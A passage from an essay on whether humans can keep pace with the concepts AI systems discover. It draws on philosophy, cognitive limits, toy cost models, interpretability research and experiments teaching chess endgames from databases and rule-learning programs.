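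An AI's legibility depends more on whether people can use a theory than on whether they find it natural. A physicist who applies quantum mechanics to a new kind of atom has a concept in the sense used here, because the theory helps with cases the physicist hasn't seen before. So a machine concept can become part of H even if it always feels strange. Legibility would then take more effort, because people would have to follow such reasoning by calculation instead of common sense.

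Machine concepts also differ from McGinn's example in that researchers can inspect them. A concept in a neural network consists of operations on numbers, and researchers who have the network can examine every one, though they may still not understand what they see. Nobody can say what the missing property of the brain in McGinn's example is, or point to anyone who understands it.

### Understanding anything that has an explanation

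The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that humans can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the main passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in which he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if human brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can use computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper. If the problem is one that no computer could fix, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

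Deutsch gives a fuller version of the argument in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that brains are general-purpose computers that can run any program, so their hardware limits only their speed and memory, and technology can extend both.

Rule and Piantadosi defend part of this claim. In 1936, Alan Turing designed an abstract model of a computer to capture what a human clerk could do with pencil and paper, and showed that some such machines can imitate all the others. Rule and Piantadosi think human minds have the same generality. If so, people with unlimited time and memory could express every possible computation, including any concept in any computer. What people can express would then be fixed only because there would be nothing left to add, and this kind of fixity doesn't support the bottleneck argument.

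Unlimited time is a large assumption, however. A network with a trillion parameters performs roughly two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A clerk who did one operation a second would need more than 60,000 years, and still wouldn't know why the network produced that word. Readers of the forum post also object that carrying out the steps doesn't amount to understanding. One imagines computing a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, with an endless notebook and endless time, and still not understanding the result well enough to connect it with anything else. Another says that a kindergartner could learn to carry out the steps of Boolean logic, but would have no idea what they were for and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

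Deutsch can agree that computing is not understanding, since the passage treats them separately. But the choice offered to Rees leaves out the possibility that a concept may have a good explanation that is too long for anyone to absorb in a lifetime. Deutsch would answer that people can add memory and speed to their brains. Perhaps they will, but until then the people who have to follow an AI's reasoning will have ordinary brains. One reader of the post says that a future self with a much enhanced mind might understand anything and still be unable to explain it to the present self.

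Premise 4 could also be true even if nothing is beyond human understanding. In the interview, Deutsch mentions someone who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Nothing about his brain prevents him. Similarly, people might be able to learn every concept that machines discover, but leave most of them unlearned because each takes more effort than they are willing to spend.

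### A few ideas at a time

The claim that people can hold only a few things in mind at once is much less controversial. The psychologist Nelson Cowan puts the limit of working memory, which keeps information available while a person thinks, at about four items. Graeme Halford and colleagues concluded that people can relate about four variables to one another at a time. Adults do not seem able to raise these limits much by trying harder, and there is no sign that the limits will rise in the next few decades, so they are fixed for the purposes of the bottleneck argument.

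But an item can be a chunk, a familiar pattern that memory handles as one thing. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols, so it cannot form a thought with six basic parts. If it first groups the parts into two chunks of three and gives each chunk its own mental symbol, it can form the thought by combining two symbols. Chunking thus widens the range of thoughts the mind can form without increasing its capacity. Fodor accepted that minds with limited resources could gain something in this way but regarded such practical limits as theoretically uninteresting, although they are most of the problem for anyone asking what people can follow.

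If a mind can combine *k* items at once, then with *d* layers of chunks it can form a concept made of *k*<sup>*d*</sup> basic parts. Three items and ten layers give the 59,049 parts of the earlier example. With four items, eight layers are enough, and a machine that could combine a hundred items would need only three. The person can reach every concept the machine can in this example, but needs more layers to do it. This is the main way a fixed capacity slows a vocabulary's growth. Practice partly compensates, because experts accumulate very large numbers of chunks. A chess master, for example, can take in at a glance a position that a beginner has to study piece by piece.

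Chunking works only when a problem can be split into pieces that a person can treat as units, which is not obvious from the number of variables. For example, a light might be controlled by a row of ten switches and be on whenever an odd number of them are up. Flipping any switch changes the result, so the rule relates far more than four variables. Yet a child can apply it by going along the row and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

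### A rule with no short description

Now suppose an engineer wires the same ten switches differently. The switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and for each one the engineer tosses a coin to decide whether the light will be on. The result is a random lookup table, so you can only know what the light will do at a given setting if you know that setting's row.

New concepts would not make this table any easier to understand. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables of this size, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits. So fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten of its 1,024 bits, and the rest have to be given more or less in full. A new vocabulary changes which tables have short descriptions, but not how many do. Somebody could invent a word for this particular table, but anyone who wanted to use the word would first have to memorise the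 1,024 results.

Anyone can write out the table's 1,024 rows, so McGinn's closure doesn't apply. A person needs only Deutsch's pencil and paper to record the table and look up the answer. Chunking doesn't help, because no pattern in the table recurs often enough to be worth learning. A determined person might memorise all 1,024 rows, but a table for 30 switches would have more than a billion.

A machine that had stored the billion rows would not understand anything a person couldn't, because the table has no explanation beyond the coin tosses that produced it. Nor is the table a concept in the sense used here, since knowing every row but one doesn't help in guessing the last. A person could also follow the machine's method by checking the row it looked up.

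Requiring a program to be legible can still hurt its performance on tasks that depend on such tables. If a task rewards knowing the billion rows, a program that may use only what people have in their heads will do little better than chance, and no amount of teaching will help. But this loss comes from the ban on looking things up, and it would disappear if the program could consult a table that people can inspect. There is also no reason for the loss to grow as AI gets better at generalising, because no system can predict rows it has never seen, and AI can do better on such a task only by storing more of them.

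A rule that is very long but not random is a greater threat to legibility. Suppose 40 switches, which have about 1.1 trillion settings, control the light by a rule whose shortest description takes 10 billion bits. This description is about a hundred times shorter than the table, so the rule has a lot of structure, and someone who knew it could predict settings that nobody had tried. But the description would fill about 17,000 books the length of *The Hobbit*, and no single person could learn it all, even if each page were easy. The rule is well outside what the AI pioneer Donald Michie called the "human window", the range of rules that people can both remember and carry out.

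We don't yet know how much of what advanced AI systems know is like this. KataGo's developer credits Go programs with many slightly better judgements, which sound more like a long list than a few deep ideas, though some may follow from principles that nobody has yet put into words. The distribution of the benefits also matters. If 1% of the 10-billion-bit rule accounts for most of the correct predictions, people can learn that part and lose little. If every page contributes equally, learning 1% recovers about 1% of the advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimistic conjecture about what people can understand may hold for each page while nearly all of the rule remains unlearned.

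### The sense the argument needs

A fixed dictionary wouldn't make premise 4 true, because people can learn to recognise things they have no word for. A fixed range of possible thoughts would make it true only if machines came to depend more and more on concepts outside that range, and neither Fodor nor McGinn shows that they will.

Limited capacity is the most promising basis for premise 4, because people can't decide to remove their limits. But these limits mainly restrict how much a person can take in at once. They restrict how much a person can eventually learn only when the material would take more than a lifetime, and even then different people can learn different parts. The limits therefore support only the weaker form of premise 4, that H grows too slowly.

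## When people can learn, the question becomes one of speed

Whether people learn too slowly depends on how fast machines discover concepts worth learning. The invented model below illustrates how the two speeds combine, using round numbers rather than estimates.

Suppose machines discover *d* useful concepts a year that no person has, and people learn *r* of them a year. The backlog of concepts that people have yet to learn then grows by *d* − *r* a year. Suppose also that each concept improves an AI's performance by a certain amount, its value, whatever other concepts the AI uses. An AI's legibility cost is the performance it loses by using only concepts people have, which equals the total value of the backlog.

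### A large backlog can cost little

Say machines have discovered 1,000 concepts and people have learned the 100 most valuable, which leaves a backlog of 900. The cost depends on how steeply value falls from the best concept to the worst:

| Value of the *i*-th best concept | Share of total value in the backlog |
|---|---|
| The same for all | 90% |
| 1/*i* | 31% |
| 1/*i*² | 0.5% |

In the middle row, the second-best concept is worth half as much as the best, and the hundredth is worth a hundredth as much. The top 100 add up to 5.19 and all 1,000 to 7.49, so the backlog of 900 concepts is worth 2.30, or 31% of the total. In the last row, people could ignore those 900 with hardly any loss. So if we know only that people understand a tenth of what machines have discovered, we can't tell from that alone whether the loss from keeping AI legible is crippling or trivial.

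### How the cost changes over time

When values follow 1/*i*, the cost has a simple approximate formula. If machines have discovered *D* concepts so far and people have learned the best *L* of them,

cost ≈ ln(*D* / *L*)

where the best concept is worth 1. Only the ratio matters. If *D* grows from 1,000 to 10,000 while *L* grows from 100 to 1,000, the backlog grows from 900 to 9,000, but the cost stays at 2.30. This assumes that machines find the most valuable concepts first. A late discovery of great value would push the cost up until people learned it.

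The cost does rise if discovery is exponential and learning is linear. Suppose the number of discovered concepts doubles every year, while people learn another 100 a year:

| Year | Discovered | Learned | Backlog | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 300 | 3,700 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32,000 | 600 | 31,400 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 1,100 | 1,022,900 | 6.8 |

In the long run the cost rises by almost 0.7 a year, but it only triples in a decade in which the backlog grows more than a thousandfold. If all concepts were equally valuable, the cost would grow as fast as the backlog. If values followed 1/*i*², the cost would fall to about a tenth of its starting level, because the 1,000 concepts people learned in that decade would be worth more than the million that machines added.

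If value falls as 1/*i* raised to a power greater than 1, everything machines could ever discover has a finite total value, and people who keep learning the best remaining concepts can eventually make the cost as small as they like. If it falls as 1/*i* or more slowly, the total has no limit, so fast enough discovery can raise the cost forever.

### How unequal concepts are

The closest thing to a measurement of this curve comes from research on why language models improve as they grow. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a model learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with those it needs most often. The model's avoidable errors come from the quanta it still lacks, much as the legibility cost here comes from the concepts people still lack. If the model needs the *k*-th quantum with a frequency proportional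 to 1/*k*<sup>α+1</sup>, its avoidable error after learning *n* quanta is proportional to 1/*n*<sup>α</sup>.

Michaud and colleagues estimated the exponent α + 1 in two ways. They got 1.083 from the errors of six language models of increasing size, leaving out a seventh, larger model that did not fit the curve. They also took 10,000 words that a small model had predicted correctly and grouped the predictions that seemed to rely on the same parts of the model. From the sizes of the groups they got about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. With 1,000 concepts discovered and 100 learned, an exponent of 1.083 gives a loss of 24%, and 1.24 gives 15%. If the second estimate is off by up to 0.2, the loss could be anywhere from 7% to 28%.

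Both exponents are above 1, so in principle people could learn enough concepts to make the value of the rest as small as they liked. But to halve that value, they would have to learn about 4,200 times as many concepts if the exponent is 1.083, and about 18 times as many if it is 1.24. These exponents describe what fairly small models need to predict ordinary text, and the curve for concepts that only machines have could be quite different. It may be flatter in Go, where KataGo's developer attributes the programs' advantage to many slightly better judgements.

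### A delay that never closes

Keeping AI legible still loses some value even if people learn concepts as fast as machines discover them. Suppose machines discover 100 concepts a year and people learn 100 a year, but each concept takes three years to learn. People are then always still learning the last three years' discoveries, which amount to 300 concepts. If all concepts are equally valuable, the loss stays at 300 concepts' worth. If the *i*-th best concept is worth 1/*i* and machines find the best concepts first, the 300 that people haven't finished learning are the least valuable so far. After ten years they account for about 5% of the value of all concepts discovered, and that share keeps falling.

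*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) presents two economic models of a similar gap, between the best technology known and the technology in use. In the simpler model, the technology in use trails the best known by a fixed delay, which is shorter if managers are better educated. If the best technology improves exponentially, the ratio between the two stays fixed. Similarly, if the number of machine-discovered concepts doubled every year, people three years behind would always have an eighth of them. The backlog would also double every year, but under 1/*i* the cost would settle at ln 8, or about 2.1.

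In Nelson and Phelps's other model, practice improves faster the further it lags behind known technology. If known technology advances at a rate λ and practice closes a fraction φ of the gap each year, the gap settles at λ/φ of the level of practice. With λ at 5% and φ at 20%, known technology ends up 25% ahead of practice, and doubling λ doubles the gap to 50%. Once the gap settles, practice grows as fast as known technology, however fast that is, but only because the model doesn't limit how much people can absorb in a year.

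Their evidence was that better-educated American farmers adopted productive innovations sooner, though they concede that family background may explain part of this. People may also adopt a technology long before they understand it, since a farmer can plant a better seed without knowing why it grows better.

### Choosing what to learn

In the model so far, people know which concepts are most valuable. If they instead picked 100 of the 1,000 at random, they would lose 90% of the value on average, whatever the curve. Knowing the ranking therefore makes no difference if all concepts are equally valuable, but it reduces the loss by 59 percentage points under 1/*i* and by almost 90 under 1/*i*².

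In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, Davies and Sankar (2025) prove a similar result about choosing which data to collect. In their example, a farmer has two fertilisers that both supply nitrogen. A farmer who knows this can test a mixture and learn about both at once. Suppose the fertilisers' effects have a correlation of 0.9, and the random variation in a harvest is as large as the farmer's initial uncertainty about each effect. By the paper's formula, the best single trial then removes 62% of that uncertainty, whereas a farmer who knew nothing about nitrogen would expect to remove 25%. If the effects were unrelated, knowing about nitrogen would not help. Davies and Sankar also show that beyond some point further concepts add nothing, because they no longer change which data the farmer would collect.

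People might have good reasons to learn other concepts before the ones that most improve performance. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish findings that scientists have verified from findings they also understand, and expect the understood share to fall if AI output outgrows people's capacity to absorb it. They would give priority to findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, that many other findings depend on, or that affect people's ability to direct research. A concept that rarely matters but whose failure could cause a disaster would come early in their order and late in one based on average performance. Following their order would reduce the legibility cost more slowly, but might well be wiser.

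### Concepts that depend on one another

Many concepts have prerequisites. Suppose each of the 1,000 concepts requires nine others that are useless on their own, and people can still learn only 100 things. If every concept has its own nine prerequisites, people can learn only the ten best concepts, and the loss under 1/*i* rises from 31% to 61%. If all the concepts share the same nine, people can learn the best 91, and the loss is 32%. So prerequisites are a serious obstacle mainly when few concepts share them. Michaud and colleagues treat their quanta as independent but suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies may be more realistic.

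Other concepts may be useful only in combination. If following a decision takes five concepts, and people have a 90% chance of knowing each, independently of the rest, they can follow only 59% of such decisions. A small backlog of unlearned concepts could then keep people from following many decisions. But Michaud and colleagues found that their models usually got better at predicting a given word at several sizes, not all at once, which suggests that several quanta each help a little. In that case, adding up the concepts' separate values is a reasonable approximation.

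A new concept can also change how useful people's existing concepts are. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes machine concepts that make known concepts relate to one another in ways that contradict what people expect. Adding such a concept to the human concepts a network uses rearranges how the network represents them. A person who learns it might have to revise several familiar ideas, which takes longer than adding one but could also make the old ideas more useful.

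### Concepts that go out of date

A machine may replace a concept with a better one before people have learned it. Suppose it discovers 100 concepts a year and people take three years to learn each one. If each concept stays useful for five years, the machine has 500 useful concepts at any time and people know 200 of them. If each stays useful for only two years, people never learn one in time. The backlog then never contains more than 200 useful concepts, but people lose the entire value of the machine's discoveries, even if they go on learning 100 outdated concepts a year. The outdated concepts might still help prepare people for later ones, as classical mechanics prepares students for quantum mechanics.

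Communities also lose concepts. Heidari and Mohseni regard understanding as durable only if each generation of researchers passes it on to the next. If people learn 100 concepts a year and lose 2% of their stock each year through forgetting and retirement, the stock stops growing at 5,000 concepts, because the yearly loss is then also 100.

### When the speeds change

AI might help people learn faster. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the research group ARC on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, considers using AI assistants to speed up science enough for human understanding to keep pace with AI. It objects that AI systems may acquire knowledge more cheaply through ordinary training than through anything resembling science. For instance, training a system to predict how proteins fold may cost far less than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does,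 so a developer with a limited budget might be unable to afford the explanations.

This is a deliberate worst case, and the ARC report doesn't estimate how likely it is. The report also gives a reason for hope, since people could examine the finished network instead of rediscovering what it contains. Understanding a concept this way might take a few years, even if discovering it independently would have taken thousands.

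Discovery might also slow down. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI can discover new knowledge, argues that genuine discoveries become rarer as a system exhausts the easy ones, so it can tolerate fewer false positives. Suppose a system accepts every genuine candidate and wrongly accepts 1% of the worthless ones. If half of all candidates are genuine, only about 1% of what it accepts is false. If one in 1,000 is genuine, false discoveries outnumber genuine ones by about ten to one. People would spend most of their learning time on concepts that don't work, and the backlog of genuine concepts waiting to be learned could grow even though machines were finding fewer.

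### What someone would have to measure

To put real numbers into the model, researchers would need to know the discovery rate, the human learning rate, the delay, the value of each concept, and which concepts depend on others.

Learning is probably the easiest to test. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking learners to predict whether a machine's concept applies in new cases, such as whether a strategic idea from a superhuman chess program fits an unfamiliar position. Testing them before and after the lessons would show how much they had learned.

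Researchers can estimate a concept's value by removing it from the machine and seeing how much worse the machine performs, or by teaching it to some people and not others and comparing the results. Davies and Sankar report that in their fieldwork in Uganda, farmers given concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers given only data.

### Why concepts are hard to count

The discovery rate is harder to measure because concepts have no natural unit. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network like the one De Santis and colleagues used to extract a list of features from an image classifier. The researcher chooses the list's length, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this length is distinct from the unknown number of features in the network.

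In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A list of its features might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both lists cover the same content. In real language models, Leask and colleagues found an "Einstein" feature that broke down into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

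A longer list may therefore not reflect more discoveries. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that an autoencoder with room for more features may keep subdividing common ones instead of finding rare ones. Leask and colleagues partly address this by adding a feature from a longer list to a shorter one and checking whether the shorter list then reproduces the network's activity better. If it does, the feature contains something new. They found that longer lists contain both new features and reworked versions of old ones.

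The features also change when researchers repeat the procedure. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a smaller language model and found that a feature from one reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Removing the features that nearly always reappeared harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many that almost never did. Researchers can therefore identify the most valuable features more reliably than they can determine the total number.

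People can also mistake results for concepts. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) argues that human mathematics relies heavily on concepts because people are so bad at computation, while a machine can find a correct proof by computing more, without building the concepts a person would need. A thousand machine proofs, such as those in OpenAI's large release of October 2026, might therefore contain hundreds of new concepts or hardly any.

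In human science, the number of papers has grown much faster than the variety of phrases in their titles. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (Milojević, 2015) counted the different phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases from the titles of papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Over the decades studied, the number of papers published each year grew exponentially, by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, while the number of different phrases per sample grew roughly linearly and only severalfold. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) found a similar contrast in papers on computational linguistics.

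These samples measure how broad a field is at one time, not how many concepts it has accumulated, and Milojević's method counts synonyms separately. But if machine discoveries follow the same pattern, counting results will suggest exponential discovery even though the number of concepts is growing far more slowly. In that case, the cost would not rise steadily as it does in the doubling example.

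The cost depends less than the backlog does on how concepts are counted. Splitting every concept into two halves, each worth half as much, doubles the backlog but leaves its total value the same. The Go experiment suggested earlier, in which the list of permitted concepts expands as players learn, would measure the cost without counting the backlog. If the restricted programs kept falling further behind, people would be learning too slowly, even if the backlog looked small.

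## Teaching people what endgame databases and rule-learning programs found

Chess endings were an early case in which a computer could play perfectly and experts could try to learn from it. An endgame database is a computed table that gives the best move in every position of an ending with few pieces. Each entry covers only one position, so the table contains no concepts in the sense used here, and anyone who wants to learn from it has to find the patterns. A rule-learning program finds some of these patterns by condensing examples into a few general rules, which people can then study. Researchers have tried teaching people from both sources, with mixed results.

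### Two masters and a table

In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a program to a conference in Toronto that defended with king and rook against king and queen. The side with the queen can win from almost every position, and chess masters expected to win against anyone. Thompson had worked backwards through all four million positions to find the best move in each, and the program looked up whichever move would delay defeat longest. Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen and failed to win in many attempts, although every position they faced was a win for them. Players learn never to separate the rook from its king in this ending, but the program did so repeatedly, and the masters couldn't find the right replies. Thompson couldn't explain the program's strategy to them, because it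 had no strategy beyond looking up moves in the table.

A computer can solve a hard problem by storing a lot, as Thompson's did, or by calculating a lot, as a program does when it searches millions of possible continuations. People can't follow either method. Michie and Johnston estimate that a person takes in about 30 bits and makes about 18 simple mental discriminations a second. At those speeds, a person would need about a year without sleep to read the 121-million-byte table for a slightly larger ending, and two months to check a search of 100 million positions, even at one discrimination per position. Michie's "human window" is the narrow range between these extremes.

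Their remedy was for engineers to give up some performance for transparency, and for programs to store their knowledge in concepts users already know. "People's mental structures cannot be changed," they wrote, "so we must change the machines'." This is the present-day rule described earlier, explicitly justified by the claim that human vocabulary is fixed. Yet the same chapter suggests that chemists who consult a giant table of answers may feel pushed to build new theories to explain those answers.

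### Two bishops against a knight

Chess players long assumed that king and two bishops could not normally beat king and knight. The defender could aim for a formation that Kling and Horwitz described in 1851, with the knight diagonally next to a corner square and the king close by. John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, suggested that Thompson compute the whole ending, which has about 250 million positions. The results, published in 1983, showed that the bishops win from all but a few positions, whether or not the defender reaches the formation. Winning can take up to 66 moves.

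Roycroft was a lifelong student of endings and a strong player, though not a master. He took one of the longest wins from the database and divided it into five phases. In the first, which may last a dozen moves, the attacker frees a trapped king or bishop. In the second, the defender makes an orderly retreat for about 14 moves and sets up the Kling and Horwitz formation. In the third, the attacker takes about eight moves to drive the defending king out so that it can't rebuild the formation in any corner. The fourth lasts more than 20 moves, and Roycroft could say little about it except that it was complex, at times excruciatingly slow, and not in any textbook. In the fifth, which takes up the last dozen moves, the defender loses the knight.

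Roycroft called the corner formation a "fortress", in inverted commas. A fortress in chess is a defensive position that the stronger side can never break, and this one only looks unbreakable. A breakable fortress is a concept in the full sense, because a player can learn from it, in any game of this kind, what the defender is aiming for and that it will not hold for ever. Roycroft's description of the long fourth phase contains no comparable idea.

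*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reprints the opening of *Expert Against Oracle*, Roycroft's account of what he did next. In October 1984 he undertook to study the ending with any help except the database, from which he could use only 12 sample variations. Researchers tested his play after this preparation, and again after he had unlimited access to the database, which let him look up every best move in any position and the number of moves still needed. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery".

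It is hard to say how much of this Roycroft owed to the database, because by the second test he had had more practice, which alone might have improved his play. He was also only one player, and unusually devoted to endings, so we can't infer from his results how an ordinary strong player would have done.

Before either test, he had already learned from the database that the ending is a win. Someone who thinks a position is drawn has little reason to play on for 60 moves trying to win it. This may have been the most valuable lesson from the database, and it was certainly the easiest to learn. If the finer points of play each added less, the value was distributed so unequally that a large backlog of unlearned points would do little harm.

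Roycroft had done better with rook against knight, another ending that nobody fully understood before there was a database for it. He said he had mastered the winning positions, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett used a database to test him in 1980, he didn't make a single inferior move. The two results suggest that the ending itself stopped him in the later experiment, rather than a general inability to learn at this level. Two bishops against a knight has one more piece, which multiplies the number of positions by up to about 60.

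### Concepts that nobody has

In the four years to 1988, Michie moved from something like the present-day rule to something like the teachable one. He now wanted machines to do more than work within existing human ideas. He and the cognitive psychologist Jean Hayes-Michie had become interested in what they called ultra-complex domains, for which people have no effective concepts and experts can't construct any unaided. The project's last and most ambitious aim was to develop programs that would find such concepts and teach them to experts.

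He and his colleagues had picked two bishops against a knight as a possible ultra-complex domain. When Roycroft partly mastered it, they turned to an ending they thought was harder, queen against two bishops, in which the longest win takes 71 moves. This carries some risk of circularity, because if researchers drop every domain that people learn to handle, the remaining ones will always seem to show that human concepts are insufficient.

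Roycroft sent the 71 moves of one such win to thirteen chess experts and asked them to describe its main features. He included his own division of the other ending into five phases as an optional model. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe all thirteen as grandmasters, but their own list gives only four that title. Three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie attribute the poor response to awe at the difficulty of the problem, but the players may just have been too busy.

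The three respondents, whom the report doesn't name, disagreed about whether the play has any structure. One found no distinct phases, only some recurring features, such as the queen's sudden long moves away from the other pieces. Another saw three clear stages: ten moves to free the white king, 33 to squeeze the defenders, and 28 to push them towards a corner, with the queen working like a sheepdog. The third, who wrote the longest reply, said that none of the manoeuvres they noticed was new. They couldn't find any pattern that would tell a player which manoeuvre to use when, and suspected that there might not be one.

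The writer of this last reply already had the concepts the method uses, such as pins, squeezes and attacks from two sides, and lacked only the rule for ordering them. If that rule is long and irregular, like the very long rules for switches and lights discussed earlier, no single new concept will supply it. But the experts had only one example game to work from, and nobody asked them to play the ending before and after studying it. Their replies therefore show how hard the win was to describe, but not how hard it was to learn.

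The respondent also thought that the computer's main contribution was to show that the queen wins at all, except against one known defensive set-up. A player who knew this would now try to win positions they might previously have agreed to draw. On teaching, the respondent wrote that "we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary". An imaginary pattern may be good enough if it helps players win positions they haven't seen, and it then counts as a concept whether or not the pattern is really in the database.

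### A program that asks for names

Meanwhile Stephen Muggleton, working on the project, was writing programs that would invent concepts from raw examples. One of them, CIGOL, learned which arrangements of two kings and a rook are illegal in chess. There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to put the three pieces on the board, and about a third of them are illegal, for instance because the kings stand next to each other.

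In the session that Michie and Hayes-Michie print, the user gave CIGOL two illegal positions. The kings were on neighbouring files (columns) in both, on the fourth and fifth ranks (rows) in one and the fifth and sixth in the other. CIGOL first proposed that a position is illegal whenever the kings are on those two files and the rook is where it was in these examples. After the user rejected this, CIGOL proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, labelled it "p39", and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent".

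The program had constructed a concept that nobody had supplied but that people already had. The procedure also favours such concepts, because at each step the user must either give the new relation a meaningful name or reject it as useless. The user is therefore likely to reject a useful relation that they don't recognise. This keeps the program's vocabulary readable but discards concepts that people might have learned with some effort. For an ultra-complex domain, where by definition people have no suitable concepts yet, the user would need to keep some relations with names like "p39" until their use became clear, much as children in Carey's account learn number words before they know what the words mean.

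Michie and Hayes-Michie planned to test how well teenagers who didn't know chess could learn the same idea of an illegal position from examples. They report no case in which a program taught an expert something new.

### Settling for a slower mate

Rules that a machine extracts from an endgame can be correct but unreadable. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that the decision trees early programs learned for chess endings, which are branching lists of questions about a position, were so complex that chess experts had trouble understanding them. The designers of a later program limited each definition to about seven clauses, based on an estimate of human short-term memory.

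Many good players find it hard to checkmate a lone king with a king, bishop and knight. Perfect play needs at most 33 moves, but the shortest route often consists of moves with no obvious purpose. The computer scientists Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko combined the database for this ending with a program that learns from an expert's explanations as well as from examples, and produced a sequence of goals that a teacher can explain. A player who follows the goals gives up the shortest mate but knows what each stage is meant to achieve.

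Those extra moves are a disadvantage of using a legible method, and they are unusually easy to measure because the database gives the shortest mate from every position. Whether they matter depends on what the player wants. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Someone who needs 45 moves for a mate that could take 33 has played 36% more moves than necessary but still wins, so the extra moves don't change the result unless the method runs past the 50-move limit.

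### Rules that make people better

Michie also gave the field a test for whether a machine has taught anybody anything. As slides for Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues' *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018) summarise his 1988 definition, an ultra-strong learning system does three things. It makes more accurate predictions as it learns, it states what it has learned in symbols people can read, and people who study those statements perform better. The comparison that later studies use is with people who study only the examples:

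explanatory effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

If the first group gets 80% of new cases right and the second 65%, the effect is 15 percentage points. Everyone has to answer without looking back at the material, so the test comes close to measuring what matters for the bottleneck argument, which is whether people can use the machine's concept on cases they haven't seen. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* and other works also list inspection time, which is how long people study a rule before they apply it. Combining the two measures would give a rough rate at which people learn a single rule.

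Muggleton and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with logic programs, which are rules written as short logical statements. Their abstract reports that in the first set, people's understanding depended on both how complex a program was and whether it used anonymous symbols for invented concepts. So a label like "p39" makes a rule harder to use. In the second set, which used a rule-learning system called Metagol, participants could not learn the target concept from examples alone, but they could apply the definition that the machine had learned. Muggleton and colleagues infer that some concepts are "hard to acquire for humans, though easy to understand" once someone explains them.

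This is the most encouraging finding in this line of work about how fast people can learn machine concepts. If they could learn them only as fast as they could have discovered them, they could almost by definition never clear the backlog. The experiment suggests that a good explanation can remove most of the difficulty, at least for a concept that fits into a short rule. But the task was simple classification, and a test right after brief study is weak evidence of whether people would still know the concept a month later.

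### Explanations that do harm

Two years later, Ai and colleagues found that a correct explanation can leave people worse off. They began with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect among students in London, pupils at a German middle school and paid volunteers online. Many of the adults already knew the game well, and the explanations overwhelmed the pupils. So the team disguised the game as the "Island Game", in which players take turns to claim nine territories, three on each of three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that every position corresponds to one in noughts and crosses.

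A rule-learning program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules use the idea of a pair, meaning two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free. The researchers had given the program this idea, and they taught it to all the participants. Everyone answered 15 test questions, studied nine training examples with the correct answers, then took a second test with rotated and reflected versions of the same positions. Half the participants also saw MIPlain's rules during training, in words and pictures. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 online volunteers with near-average scores on the first test.

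| Position | What the rule requires | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete an island or a set of resources | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent with none | Better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can still win in two | Worse scores (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Because the study tested three kinds of position, a cautious correction requires a p-value below about 0.017 for each, and only the harmful effect meets that threshold. A smaller sample of students in Bavaria can't show whether this is right, because only two of the nine students in the comparison studied without explanations.

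Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits to account for this pattern. An explanation can't help if applying it takes as much mental work as solving the problem directly, which would explain why explanations made no difference to one-move wins. An explanation does harm if its rule is too complex to absorb, because people learn only part of the rule and apply it wrongly. When the researchers asked participants to describe their strategy for three-move wins, nobody in any group gave an answer that met the standard for high quality.

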